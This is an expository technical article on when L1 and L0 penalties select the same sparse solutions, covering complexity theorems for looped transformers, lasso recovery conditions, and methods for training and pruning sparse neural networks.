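### Musat's theorem

Musat considers a transformer that applies one block of weights repeatedly, adding a position to its working memory each time, until it signals that it has finished. Such a looped network can run any program. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and lies below a fixed maximum, so a single weight cannot store a corpus in its digits.

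Let K be a function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest program in bits. Among all looped networks that compute the function, take the one with the smallest sum of |w|ᵖ over its weights, where p is 1 for L1 and 2 for L2. The theorem states that

smallest Σ|wᵢ|ᵖ / δᵖ ≈ K / log₂ K

and that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. For a function with a million-bit shortest program, the right-hand side is about 50,000. Musat states the theorem for p of at least 1, but the same proof works for the number of nonzero weights.

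The proof of the lower bound turns a network with s nonzero weights into a program. At most s units receive any input through a nonzero weight, and deleting the others changes nothing, so each remaining matrix has at most roughly s rows and s columns. The program lists the nonzero weights. It needs a few bits per weight to record how many are in each row, a few more for the values, since only a fixed number of values are possible, and log₂ s bits for each weight's column. With a fixed-size simulator added, the program is about s log₂ s bits long and computes the same function. The shortest program, of length K, can't be longer than that, so s must be at least about K / log₂ K. Every nonzero weight is at least δ in size and adds at least 1 to the sum on the left, so the bound also holds for the sum.

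To prove the upper bound, Musat turns a program into a network. The program is stored in a square matrix whose entries are all either 0 or δ, and its bits determine which entries are nonzero. A b × b matrix with k nonzero entries has at least (b²/k)ᵏ possible patterns, so with suitable sizes about n / log₂ n nonzero entries are enough for a program of n bits. A small circuit uses a row pointer and a column pointer to read one entry each time the network loops, and the network can then run the program. The circuit needs about 11 weights per row, and its total number of weights grows more slowly than the number of nonzero entries in the matrix.

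The value of a nonzero weight carries at most a constant number of bits, while its position among s columns carries log₂ s bits, which grows with s. In a large network, nearly all the information is therefore in the positions of the nonzero weights.

This is also why the penalties agree. The stored weights all equal δ, so each adds exactly 1 to Σ|w|ᵖ/δᵖ for any p, and 1 to the count. After this scaling, L0, L1 and L2 differ only in the reader's contribution, whose share of the total vanishes in the limit.

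Neither kind of error arises for the networks the theorem covers. It assumes that weights can't hide information in their precision. A looped network also doesn't need thousands of nonzero weights for a convolution, because it can store the short instruction and apply it repeatedly.

If λ, the penalty per nonzero weight, is about the logarithm of the best total description length, the penalised optimum compresses the data about as well as the best two-part code. For a total of a million bits, λ is about 20 bits per weight, close to the 17 to 21 bits in the example with 20 nonzero weights.

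### How far the theorem reaches

The convergence is slow. With the matrix sizes in Musat's proof, a million-bit program takes about 375,000 nonzero entries, compared with 50,000 in the limit. Better sizes reduce the stored program and its reader to about 160,000 weights, still three times the limit.

The penalties come to agree even more slowly. Suppose that weights come in steps of 1/128. The reader has about nine weights of size 1 for each row of the matrix. If each penalty is scaled so that a stored weight adds 1, each of the reader's weights adds 128 under L1 and 16,384 under L2. For the million-bit program, the reader would add about 3 million under L1 and 370 million under L2, compared with 375,000 for the program itself. A reader with a lower total may exist, but the theorem does not guarantee that weight decay and a parameter count prefer the same network at this size. The gap shrinks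 with coarser weights. If the only values are −1, 0 and 1, the three penalties are equal for every network, since each nonzero weight adds 1 to all of them.

The result also requires the network to have a loop and unlimited working memory. A network with a fixed number of layers can't run every program, so even when a rule has a short program, the network may not be able to use it.

The theorem covers only the best possible network, which can be very different from the one that training finds. On a parity task, Shaw and colleagues found that training from random weights never came close to the short solution they had built by hand.

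Musat also asked whether small weights amount to a prior that favours short programs, as Solomonoff's method requires, and found a partial negative answer. If one draws the weights of ever larger networks independently at random, almost none of the networks ever produces an output when the expected number of nonzero weights stays finite, and almost none has a small norm when that number grows without limit. So the theorem supports picking the single network with the smallest penalty, but not Solomonoff's average over all models.

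### Circuit size instead of program length

For networks without a loop, the number of operations may be a better measure of simplicity than the length of the program. A three-line program can run for a billion steps, but such a network has to lay out each step separately. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, therefore compares networks with circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, and measures a function's complexity by the number of gates needed to approximate it. By this measure the layer of neighbour differences isn't especially simple, because a circuit has to perform all 999 subtractions. Jacot notes that circuit size is a poor guide when a rule's running time is much longer than its description.

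The networks are ResNets, in which each layer adds its result to its input. The penalty, R, is a weighted version of L1. In its simplest form, it multiplies the absolute value of each weight by how strongly the output responds to that weight, then sums the results, so a large weight with no effect on the output adds nothing.

Jacot motivates this with a pruning argument, in which weights are deleted at random, the important ones less often, and the remaining weights are scaled up so that the average stays the same. With the best choice of probabilities, about R²/ε² weights are enough to keep the error near ε. If R is 10 and ε is 0.1, that is 10,000 weights, however large the original network was. The argument is only approximate, and the rigorous proof uses a more complicated penalty.

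The theorem bounds this penalty above and below in terms of circuit size, though less tightly than Musat's theorem relates weights to program length. Minimising the penalty guarantees a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size, so if 1,000 gates are enough, the guarantee allows about a million. Jacot suspects that this worst case may apply only to functions with very irregular intermediate steps. For functions composed of sufficiently smooth steps, the guarantee is much closer to the optimum.

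The result holds for functions that are hard to approximate, where halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. Jacot calls this regime "harder than Monte Carlo", because averaging random samples needs four times as many samples to halve the error, and argues from measured error rates that language models are far inside it. In this regime, the circuit complexity of a sum of functions is at most a constant times the sum of their complexities. The problem is then close to convex, meaning roughly that it has no misleading local optima, whereas no known method for finding the smallest circuit is much better than brute force. Jacot hopes to prove from this that training reaches a near-optimal solution, but has not yet done so.

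## When does L1 pick the same solution as L0?

Mathematicians know fairly exactly when the two penalties agree in a linear model, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of its input features. Learning the rule here means finding the features with nonzero weights, called the support, and the right values for those weights. Statisticians call the L0 version of this problem best subset selection. The L1 version is the lasso, short for least absolute shrinkage and selection operator (*A Tutorial on Regression Analysis*, 2025).

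### Why L1 is easier to minimise

According to *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, Natarajan's proof that minimising L0 is NP-hard and the one by Davis and colleagues both start from exact cover by 3-sets, a problem that no known method solves quickly in every case. Given 3k objects and a list of triples of them, the problem is to decide whether some k of the triples cover every object exactly once. In the regression version, each triple becomes a feature with a 1 for each of its three objects and a 0 for the rest, and the target is 1 for every object. Since k features cover at most 3k objects, they can fit the target exactly only if their triples don't overlap. So a method that always finds the sparsest exact fit would also solve exact cover by 3-sets.

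This describes the worst case, and particular problems can be easier. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) reports one run with 500 observations and 100 features in which a commercial solver found the best of the 186 billion possible 8-feature models in about three minutes. Most problems of that size took the solver an hour or more, while the lasso took under 0.01 seconds for 100 values of λ.

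The lasso is fast because its objective is convex. A straight line between two points on a convex function's graph never runs below the graph, so a method that only goes downhill can't get stuck in a bad local minimum. The L0 count isn't convex, and L1 is its closest convex substitute. For one coefficient w between −1 and 1, the count is 0 at w = 0 and 1 everywhere else. A convex function that never exceeds the count is at most 0 at w = 0 and at most 1 at w = ±1, so it is at most |w| in between. The largest such function is therefore |w|, called the convex envelope of the count. If every coefficient lies between −R and R, the envelope is the L1 norm divided by R.

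Stanford University's lecture slides *ℓ1-Norm Methods for Convex-Cardinality Problems* reach the same result with switches. Each coefficient w has a switch that is 0 or 1, |w| can be at most R times its switch, and the sum of the switches is minimised. If the switches can take any value from 0 to 1, the minimum sets each one to |w|/R, so the sum becomes the L1 norm divided by R. This minimum can't exceed the smallest possible count of nonzero coefficients, because allowing more values can only lower a minimum or leave it unchanged. The slides call L1 a heuristic because the coefficients that minimise it may not minimise the count.

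Replacing L0 with L1 can also fail completely. *Convex Envelopes of Complexity Controlling Penalties* points out that an L1 penalty on a list of probabilities produces no zeros, because probabilities sum to 1, which makes the penalty constant.

In regression, the L1 penalty does produce coefficients that are exactly zero. Suppose there are two coefficients and their L1 norm may be at most 1. The allowed values form a diamond with its corners on the axes, so one coefficient is zero at each corner. The best allowed point is where the contours of the training loss, spreading out from the unpenalised best fit, first touch the diamond. *Frugal Machine Learning* (2021) explains that they are more likely to touch at a point where a coefficient is zero than they would be with an L2 limit, which gives a disc with no corners. If the unpenalised fit is (3, 0.5) and the contours are circles, the best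 allowed point is (1, 0) for the diamond and about (0.99, 0.16) for a disc of radius 1.

### Soft and hard thresholding

With a single coefficient, both problems have a simple formula. Let z be the estimate that fits the data best without a penalty, and choose w to minimise

½(w − z)² + λ × penalty

Under L0, keeping w = z costs λ, and setting w to zero costs z²/2. The solution therefore keeps z unchanged if |z| is above √(2λ) and otherwise deletes it. This is hard thresholding. Under L1, the solution moves z towards zero by λ and stops at zero if it gets there, which is soft thresholding. With λ = 1, the L0 cutoff is 1.41, and the results are these:

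| Unpenalised estimate z | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

In the first row, L1 gives 2 instead of 3 because it shrinks the coefficients it keeps. A larger λ doesn't help, because soft thresholding uses the same number as the cutoff and the amount to subtract. To delete everything below 1.41, as L0 does here, L1 also has to subtract 1.41 from every coefficient it keeps.

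Hard thresholding has the drawback of being sensitive to noise near the threshold. If noise moves z from 1.41 to 1.42, the L0 solution jumps from 0 to 1.42, while the L1 solution barely changes. Hastie and colleagues call L0 the more "aggressive" method for this kind of reason.

The same formulas apply to a model with many features if the features are uncorrelated and have the same scale, because each coefficient can then be estimated separately. Both penalties keep the coefficients whose unpenalised estimates are largest, so for every L0 penalty there is an L1 penalty that selects exactly the same features. The only difference is that L1 also shrinks the coefficients it keeps.

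### A case where L1 picks the denser solution

Take two observations with the target (1, 1) and three features:

- a = (1, 0)
- b = (0, 1)
- c = (0.4, 0.4)

The target can be written as 2.5 × c, which uses one feature and has an L1 norm of 2.5, or as a + b, which uses two features and has an L1 norm of 2. L0 therefore favours the first solution and L1 the second. Mixtures of the two also have a higher L1 norm than a + b, since each unit of c raises the norm by 0.2.

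The L1 relaxation still gives a valid lower bound on the number of features. If no coefficient may exceed 2.5 in absolute value and the smallest L1 norm of an exact fit is 2, then an exact fit needs at least 2/2.5 = 0.8 features, so at least one. But the coefficients with that smallest norm use two.

If the third feature is rescaled to (0.6, 0.6), for example by measuring it in different units, the one-feature solution becomes 1.67 × c. Its L1 norm of 1.67 is below 2, so L1 now agrees with L0. The switch happens at (0.5, 0.5), while L0 picks the one-feature solution at any scale. Because L1's choice depends on the units, statisticians usually rescale all features to the same length before running a lasso. If the features have equal lengths and no two are parallel, L1 always finds a one-feature exact solution when one exists. There is no such guarantee for solutions with two or more features.

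### When L1 recovers the sparsest exact fit

L1 and L0 pick different solutions in the example because the coefficients (0.4, 0.4, −1) produce a prediction of zero, so adding any multiple of them to a solution gives another solution. When such a combination exists, adding a multiple of it can lower the L1 norm, depending on how its magnitude is spread across the coefficients.

Suppose the true solution uses k features, and let h be any nonzero change to the coefficients that leaves every prediction the same. Adding h lowers the L1 norm by at most the sum of its absolute values on the k features in use, and raises it by the sum of its absolute values on the others, whose coefficients were zero. The true solution therefore has the smallest L1 norm if, for every such h, any k entries contribute less than half of the total absolute value. This condition is called the null space property. In the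 example with k = 1, h is (0.4, 0.4, −1), and the last entry contributes 1 out of a total of 1.8, or 56%, so the property fails. With the third feature at (0.6, 0.6), it contributes 1 out of 2.2, or 45%, and the property holds.

Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, explain that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. L1 recovers every solution with up to k nonzero coefficients exactly when it holds. A better-known condition, the restricted isometry property, is only sufficient. It requires the feature matrix A to roughly preserve the length of every sparse coefficient vector w:

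(1 − δ) × Σwᵢ² ≤ Σ(Aw)ᵢ² ≤ (1 + δ) × Σwᵢ²

This means the features in any small group must be nearly perpendicular to one another. If the condition holds with δ below √2 − 1 (about 0.41) for every w with up to 2k nonzero entries, then L1 recovers every solution with up to k features.

Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that computing the best constant for either condition is NP-hard, so in general there is no quick way to check whether L1 can safely replace L0 on a given set of features.

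### How many observations L1 needs

Random features avoid this difficulty because they satisfy the conditions with high probability once there are enough observations. The Stanford slides give the standard result of Candès, Donoho, Romberg, Tao and others that, for suitable random features, L1 recovers a solution with k nonzero coefficients out of n if the number of noiseless observations is at least a constant times k log n. An exact L0 search is harder to carry out but needs only 2k observations. Two different solutions with k features each would differ by a combination of at most 2k features that adds up to zero, and 2k random features with 2k observations have no such combination.

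With noise, Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, located the point at which the lasso starts to find the right support. For independent Gaussian features, it is at about

2k ln(n − k) + k + 1 observations

As the problem grows, the probability of success approaches 1 if there are far more observations than this number, and 0 if there are far fewer. The formula gives about 390 observations for 20 relevant features out of 10,000 and about 574 for 20 out of a million, so a hundredfold increase in useless features raises the number of observations needed by less than half.

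*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) compares the L1 and L2 penalties for logistic regression, a linear model that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label. If a few features are enough to predict well, the number of examples that L1 needs grows with the logarithm of the total number of features. L2 can need a number of examples that grows in proportion to the total number of features, even if only one feature matters.

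Rotating the inputs doesn't change the L2 penalty, so an L2-penalised model makes the same predictions when it is trained and tested on rotated inputs. A rule that depends only on the first feature is therefore as hard for it to learn as a rotated version that depends on all n features. Ng proved that any method with this rotational symmetry needs at least on the order of n/ε examples to reach error ε on some problem where the label depends only on whether the first feature is above a threshold. L1 lacks this symmetry, so the lower bound doesn't apply to it.

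Ng's result applies beyond L2 to other methods with the same symmetry, including the perceptron, most support vector machines, and neural networks trained by backpropagation from random starting weights with no preferred direction. Training an ordinary network therefore does not inherently favour rules that use few inputs.

Ng also ran the comparison with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 features, one of them relevant. As the number of features grew, the L1 model's error stayed very low, while the L2 model's error quickly approached 50%, the same as guessing. With many features, L1 also did better when three features were relevant and when each feature was half as relevant as the one before.

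These tests all had sparse rules, and the advantage depends on that. The blog post *Generalization Toy Models* fitted linear models with 1,000 features to 700 examples. When the true coefficients were mostly zero, the lasso predicted new data much better than the L2 penalty. When the coefficients pointed in a random direction, so that every feature mattered a little, the L2 penalty predicted better. The L2 model's error was almost the same in both cases, as Ng's symmetry implies.

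### Correlated features

Wainwright's formula is for independent features, and real features are often correlated. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, found the condition that decides whether the lasso can still identify the right ones. For each irrelevant feature:

1. Predict it from the relevant features by ordinary regression.
2. Multiply each resulting coefficient by +1 or −1, the sign of that relevant feature's true coefficient.
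3. Add up the results.

The sum must lie strictly between −1 and 1. Zhao and Yu call this the irrepresentable condition, because the relevant features must not represent an irrelevant one too well. With a fixed number of features, the condition is necessary and sufficient for the lasso to find the right features and signs as the data grow, apart from a technicality about sums that approach −1 or 1.

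In their simplest example, there are 1,000 observations and the target is 2X₁ + 3X₂ plus noise. The target doesn't depend on a third feature, X₃ = ⅔X₁ + ⅔X₂ + ⅓e, where e is separate noise. The coefficients on X₁ and X₂ in X₃ sum to 4/3, so the condition fails. The lasso selected X₃ before either of the true features and never dropped it, whatever λ was.

When the true coefficients are (2, 3, 0), giving X₃ a small coefficient w and lowering the other two by ⅔w each to compensate reduces the L1 norm from 5 to 5 − w/3. The squared error rises only in proportion to w², so for a small enough w the penalty falls by more than the error rises. Including a little of X₃ therefore always lowers the lasso's objective. If the target is −2X₁ + 3X₂ instead, the same substitution increases the size of one coefficient and decreases the other's. The norm then rises by w, and the lasso correctly leaves X₃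 out.

Zhao and Yu also tested how often the condition holds for random correlation matrices, of the kind one gets by measuring n independent features on only n cases. These are the percentages that met it:

| Number of features | One eighth relevant | One quarter relevant | Half relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 72.7 | 33.8 |
| 32 | 83.1 | 22.3 | 1.3 |
| 256 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |

So the lasso is a reasonable way to find a few relevant features, but a poor one when many are relevant and the features are correlated. A simple sufficient condition also gets stricter as the number of relevant features, k, grows. The lasso can be relied on to find them when every correlation between features is clearly below 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.11 for five relevant features and 0.026 for twenty.

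The lasso can still predict well when the condition fails. Zhao and Yu cite a result by Knight and Fu that, under mild conditions, the lasso's coefficients converge to the true ones as the data grow, if λ grows more slowly than the number of observations. In the example, the coefficient of X₃ would then approach zero without reaching it, so the model would still include X₃. This matters if the aim is to read the rule off the model, or if the test data come from a source where X₃ no longer follows X₁ and X₂.

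Features that are nearly copies of each other cause a related problem. With two identical features, the coefficients (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same L1 norm, so the penalty is the same whether the model uses one or both. *Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) treats it as established that, in a group of extremely correlated features, the lasso is far more likely to select one feature than the whole group. L0 also selects one, and *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) recommends it for such data. If the features form tight clusters, L0 with the right number of features finds the correct clusters under the paper's assumptions, though finding the exact feature within each cluster may take far more data.

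### Remedies for shrinkage

Zhao and Yu attribute the lasso's mistakes to shrinkage. The penalty keeps the coefficients of relevant features below their true values, and the lasso compensates by including irrelevant features that are correlated with them. Statisticians have therefore looked for penalties that shrink large coefficients less.

Hui Zou's adaptive lasso keeps the L1 penalty but gives each coefficient its own λ, which is smaller when a first estimate of that coefficient is larger. With λ divided by |z| in the one-coefficient problem, an estimate of 3 shrinks only to 2.67, while an estimate of 0.8 still goes to zero. One can also repeat the procedure, using each solution to set the penalties for the next. The Stanford slides give an example with 50 variables and 100 linear constraints. The plain L1 solution had 44 nonzero variables, the repeated version had 36, and an exact search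 found a minimum of 32.

The relaxed lasso uses the lasso to choose features, refits those features without a penalty, and takes a weighted average of the two sets of coefficients. With all the weight on the refit, the 3 in the example stays at 3. Barth and von Petersenn adapt this method to neural networks. The method removes the shrinkage but can't restore a feature that the lasso missed, and it drops a wrongly selected feature only if the tuning moves to a larger λ. Another option is to run an L0 search on the features that the lasso selected, which Zhao and Yu found to select the right model in their simulations.

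Nonconvex penalties such as SCAD and MC+ rise like L1 near zero and then level off, so they don't shrink large coefficients. However, they bring back the local minima that L1 avoids. Hastie and colleagues expected such penalties to perform somewhere between the lasso and L0.

Exact L0 solvers have improved as well. They use branch and bound, which discards whole groups of feature subsets once it can prove that none of them beats the best model found so far. A solver often finds the best model long before it can prove that no other is better, so much of the computation goes into the proof. *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs* (Liu, Shafiee and Lodi, 2025) speeds up the calculation of the bounds for large problems, and *El0ps* (2025) provides a general exact solver as a Python package.

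Approximate L0 methods can be better than L1 at finding the support. *Fast Best Subset Selection* (2018) tested a fast approximate L0 algorithm on highly correlated features. Its probability of finding the complete support reached 1 at about 900 observations. The lasso, the relaxed lasso and the elastic net, which adds an L2 penalty to the lasso, did not find it at any sample size tested. The nonconvex MC+ penalty found it about 30% of the time with 1,000 observations.

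### Which predicts better when the data are noisy

Finding the right support and predicting well are different goals, and shrinkage can help with the second. Hastie and colleagues compared the methods at different signal-to-noise ratios, meaning the variance of the predictable part of the target divided by the variance of the noise. At a ratio of 1, a perfect model explains half of the target's variance. At 0.25, which they regard as more typical of noisy observational data, it explains a fifth.

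The lasso predicted better at low signal-to-noise ratios and L0 at high ones. With 5 relevant features, the two were equal at a ratio of about 1.22 for 100 observations and 10 features, and at about 0.42 for 500 observations and 100 features. With 1,000 features and at most 100 observations, L0 often didn't overtake the lasso even at 6, the highest ratio tested. But the solver was limited to three minutes per model size and proved its answer optimal for fewer than 2 of every 50 sizes in those settings, so the test may understate how well exact L0 would do.

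L0 does badly on noisy data partly because searching for the best features fits some of the noise. Hastie and colleagues quantified this using effective degrees of freedom, which measure how closely a model's predictions follow random changes in the training targets. A lasso model's effective degrees of freedom equal its expected number of nonzero coefficients, because shrinkage offsets the effect of the search. An L0 model can have many more effective degrees of freedom than nonzero coefficients.

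When Hastie and colleagues tuned λ for the best predictions, the lasso kept many more features than were relevant, because its sparser models shrank the coefficients too much. The relaxed lasso was the best method overall. It matched the lasso at low signal-to-noise ratios and L0 at high ones, and its models were as sparse as those of L0 except at low ratios.

In the simulations in *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017), plain L0 predicted poorly at low signal-to-noise ratios. With an added L1 or L2 penalty, L0 predicted about as well as the best L1 or L2 models and used far fewer features. On a leukaemia data set, the best model overall combined L0 and L1 and used 8 features. The best L1 model used about 30, and the best plain L0 model used 3 but predicted poorly.

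## How is a neural network trained under an L0 or L1 penalty?

Unlike the lasso's objective, the training loss of a neural network isn't convex, so no method is sure to find its lowest point. Networks are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter and moves each parameter a small distance downhill, equal to the slope times a number called the learning rate. The L0 penalty has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

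Researchers have got around this by making the presence of each weight random and penalising the probability that it is present, by using L1 and then undoing the shrinkage it causes, or by replacing the count of nonzero weights with a continuous function that approximates it. Often they drop the penalty and delete the smallest weights during training instead.

### Random gates

Louizos and colleagues write each weight as v × z, where v is an ordinary number and z is a gate that is 1 (open) if the weight is present and 0 (closed) if it is absent. The L0 norm is the number of open gates. If each gate is open at random with its own probability π, the expected L0 norm is the sum of these probabilities, which has a slope with respect to each π.

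Barth and von Petersenn prove that making the gates random doesn't change the best solution. Suppose the total loss averages 3.1 when one gate is open and 3.0 when it is shut. If the gate is open with probability π, the overall average is 3.0 + 0.1π, which is lowest at π = 0. The average is linear in each gate's probability, so at its minimum every gate is either certain to be open or certain to be shut.

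The training loss is harder to handle than the penalty. A gate that can only be 0 or 1 has no slope, and general-purpose estimates of how the loss depends on π are very noisy. Louizos and colleagues therefore designed a random gate, with what they call a hard concrete distribution, that often lands on exactly 0 or exactly 1 but can also land in between. Each gate has one trainable number, a, which controls how open it tends to be. With their settings, a gate gets its value in four steps:

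1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((ln u − ln(1 − u) + a) / β), where β is 2/3 and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The result is between 0 and 1.
3. Stretch it to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 by computing 1.2s − 0.1.
4. Clip it, so that anything below 0 becomes exactly 0 and anything above 1 becomes exactly 1.

For a = 0, u = 0.1 gives s = 0.036, which is stretched to −0.057 and then clipped to 0. Similarly, u = 0.3 gives a gate of 0.16, and u = 0.9 gives a gate of 1. Without stretching, the gate could get close to 0 but never reach it.

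For a given u, the gate changes smoothly with a, so gradient descent can adjust a. Each training step draws a set of gates, computes the loss with the gated weights, and updates both v and a. The penalty needs no random draws, because the probability that a gate is not zero has an exact formula:

sigmoid(a + β ln(1.1/0.1)) = sigmoid(a + 1.6)

The penalty is λ times the sum of these probabilities. It acts on the gates, not v, so it doesn't shrink the weights directly. After training, each gate is fixed at 1.2 × sigmoid(a) − 0.1, clipped as before.

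| a | Probability that the gate is nonzero in training | Gate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| −3 | 0.20 | 0 |

A weight ends up at exactly zero only if a is below −2.4, which means its gate was nonzero in fewer than 31% of the draws. A network can therefore have many zeros at each training step but none after training.

Louizos and colleagues reported that gates slightly improved on dropout in an image classifier, with an error of 3.83% against 3.89% on CIFAR-10. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, put gates on the individual weights of the same kind of network and got zeros during training but none in the finished network. Settings that did leave zeros there significantly reduced accuracy. The original improvement may therefore come more from random switching, as in dropout, than from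 having fewer parameters.

One gate can also control a whole group of weights, such as all the weights leaving one unit. The penalty for the group is then the number of weights in it times the probability that the gate is nonzero. Louizos and colleagues used this version in their experiments because removing whole units saves computation on ordinary hardware. In a digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, the gates kept 266 inputs, 88 units in the first hidden layer and 33 in the second. This left about 26,600 of the 266,200 weights, and the error was 1.8%.

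Bergamin, Confalonieri and Aiolli (2025), in *(Sometimes) Less is More*, put the gates on a network that can be converted into logical rules. In the converted network every weight is 0 or 1, and a 1 means a condition belongs to a rule. The number of nonzero weights is then the total length of the rules, so the L0 penalty directly favours shorter rules.

### Gates without sampling

Random draws make the slopes noisy. Barth and von Petersenn avoid the draws with a method called probabilistic minimax pruning (PMMP). It relies on an exact formula for the average of a squared difference over a random gate, since there is no such formula for the average loss of a whole network.

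They keep two versions of every weight. The network computes its output with an ordinary weight θ, and a separate gated version v × z has to match it. A term u × (θ − vz)² penalises any mismatch, and its average over the random gate is

u(θ − vπ)² + u v² π(1 − π)

The full objective adds the training loss and λ times the sum of the probabilities. Training adjusts θ, v and π to lower this total and u to raise it, which penalises a mismatch more and more heavily.

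The square is needed because, with a plain difference, training could shrink π to 0.01 and grow v to 100 times θ, which would keep the product the same while nearly eliminating the penalty. With the square, the last term for θ = 1 would be u × 100² × 0.01 × 0.99, or 99u. This term is zero only when the gate is fully open or shut, or when v is zero.

PMMP compresses less than simpler methods and loses more accuracy. Barth and von Petersenn suspect that this is because PMMP lowers the objective in some variables while raising it in others, which can make training cycle. For example, if x moves to lower the product x × y and y moves to raise it, then from (1, 0), y rises because x is positive, x then falls because y is positive, and once x is negative, y falls too. The pair circles around (0, 0) without settling there.

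They tried two remedies, and neither solved the problem. The first made each side respond to the average of the other side's past values. The second, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), alternates between training the ordinary weights and replacing the gated copy with the best sparse match. They showed that the exact solution to the replacement step is hard thresholding with a cutoff of √(2λ/ρ), where ρ sets how strongly the two copies are tied together.

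### L1, then fine-tuning

Gradient descent can use the L1 penalty directly. At each step, the penalty moves every weight towards zero by the learning rate times λ. But ordinary gradient descent almost never makes a weight exactly zero. Suppose the penalty moves weights by 0.01 per step, and a weight of 0.004 has no effect on the training loss. The next step takes that weight to −0.006, the one after returns it to 0.004, and it keeps alternating between these two values.

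A proximal step solves this by taking a gradient step on the training loss alone and then applying soft thresholding, which sets the weight of 0.004 to exactly 0. The weight stays at 0 as long as the slope of the training loss with respect to it is smaller than λ in absolute value, whatever the learning rate. In practice, the slope is computed on a small random batch of examples at each step, so a weight may still occasionally leave zero and return.

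Proximal steps don't remove the shrinkage. Relaxed L1, the network version of the relaxed lasso, handles it in three stages:

1. Train with the L1 penalty until the set of weights that matter has stabilised.
2. Set the small weights to zero and keep them there.
3. Remove the penalty and continue training the others, so that they can grow back.

For ImageNet, Barth and von Petersenn trained for 90 passes through the data with the penalty, then for up to 10 more without it. They used ordinary gradient steps for L1, so the zeros came from the second stage. The method has one penalty setting to tune, λ, and training collapsed at the highest values they tried.

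### Smooth versions of the count

A curve that levels off can avoid most of the shrinkage from the start. One option is to replace the L0 norm with

Σ (1 − e^(−β|wᵢ|))

where β sets how sharply the curve rises. With β = 5, the parameters (3, 0, −0.5, 0) score 1 + 0.92 = 1.92, close to the true count of 2. The slope is 5 next to zero, 0.41 at a weight of 0.5 and about 0.0000015 at a weight of 3, so large weights are practically free of any pull. The penalty that Weigend and colleagues used around 1990 also levels off, but its slope fades to nothing near zero, so it leaves many weights small instead of removing them.

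*On the Compression of Neural Networks Using ℓ0-Norm Regularization and Weight Pruning* (2021) combined a smooth approximation of the number of nonzero weights with an L2 penalty. Barth and von Petersenn found that the L2 penalty was rarely worth the extra tuning. They also tried two other curves in place of the exponential, but neither was consistently better.

This approach pulls strongly on weights near zero, which can trap a weight there before it becomes useful, and it barely pulls on large weights, even those that do nothing. Barth and von Petersenn got more stable training and better final results by starting with a weak penalty, or none, and strengthening it later. The user also has to choose β. On digit classification, changing β had much the same effect as changing λ, so either could stay fixed while the other was tuned, but on CIFAR-10 both needed tuning.

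### Choosing the threshold

Training with ordinary gradient steps under either relaxed L1 or the smooth count leaves many tiny weights instead of zeros, so a threshold is needed to determine which ones to delete. A fixed threshold is awkward because deleting every weight smaller than, say, 0.01 in magnitude may be harmless under one λ and ruin the network under another.

Barth and von Petersenn instead choose how much the loss may rise, such as 1%, and search for the largest threshold that stays within that limit. They call this method threshold adaptive mask determination (TAMADE). It starts halfway between zero and the largest weight, deletes every weight below that point and measures the loss. If the rise is acceptable, it tries a higher threshold, and if not, a lower one, halving the remaining range each time. If the largest weight is 1, finding the threshold to within 10⁻⁷ takes 24 trials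 and no training. The search assumes that deleting more weights doesn't lower the loss, which should be roughly true once the threshold is high enough to matter.

Deleting some weights can leave others that no longer affect the output but still add to the count of nonzero weights, such as the incoming weights of a unit that has lost all its outgoing ones. To remove such weights, Barth and von Petersenn feed the network one random input with a random target, compute the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and delete every weight whose slope is exactly zero.

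### Keeping only the largest weights

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values. *On Model Compression for Neural Networks* (2023) describes this as finding the matrix closest to the original with a given number of nonzero entries. Deleting a weight w adds w² to the squared distance between the two matrices, so deleting the smallest weights changes the matrix least.

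The sparse matrix closest to the original doesn't necessarily compute the most similar function. A weight of 0.1 on an input that is usually around 100 adds about 10 to the result, while a weight of 1 on an input around 0.1 adds only 0.1. Magnitude pruning would delete the weight of 0.1 first, even though it contributes more. If training continues afterwards, the remaining weights can adjust to compensate.

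A gradual version therefore deletes more and more weights during training, and lets a deleted weight return if later updates make it large again. Gale and colleagues used this version. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) applied the rule after every update by AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, to get language models whose inner workings people can read. They keep the largest entries of each weight matrix and set all others to exactly zero. The user sets the number of nonzero weights directly, so there is no λ to tune. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

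The network started dense, and the number of nonzero weights fell steadily over the first half of training. The learning rate rose as that number fell, and without this increase, the gradual reduction gave no benefit. Limiting the size of each update proved essential for stable training. Each unit also kept at least four nonzero weights, because units with fewer were likely to stop working altogether.

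Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because of the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers, but scattered nonzero weights would have to use its other circuits, which can do only about 60 trillion. Training also computes gradients for all the weights, including the zeros, because any of them might become large enough to return.

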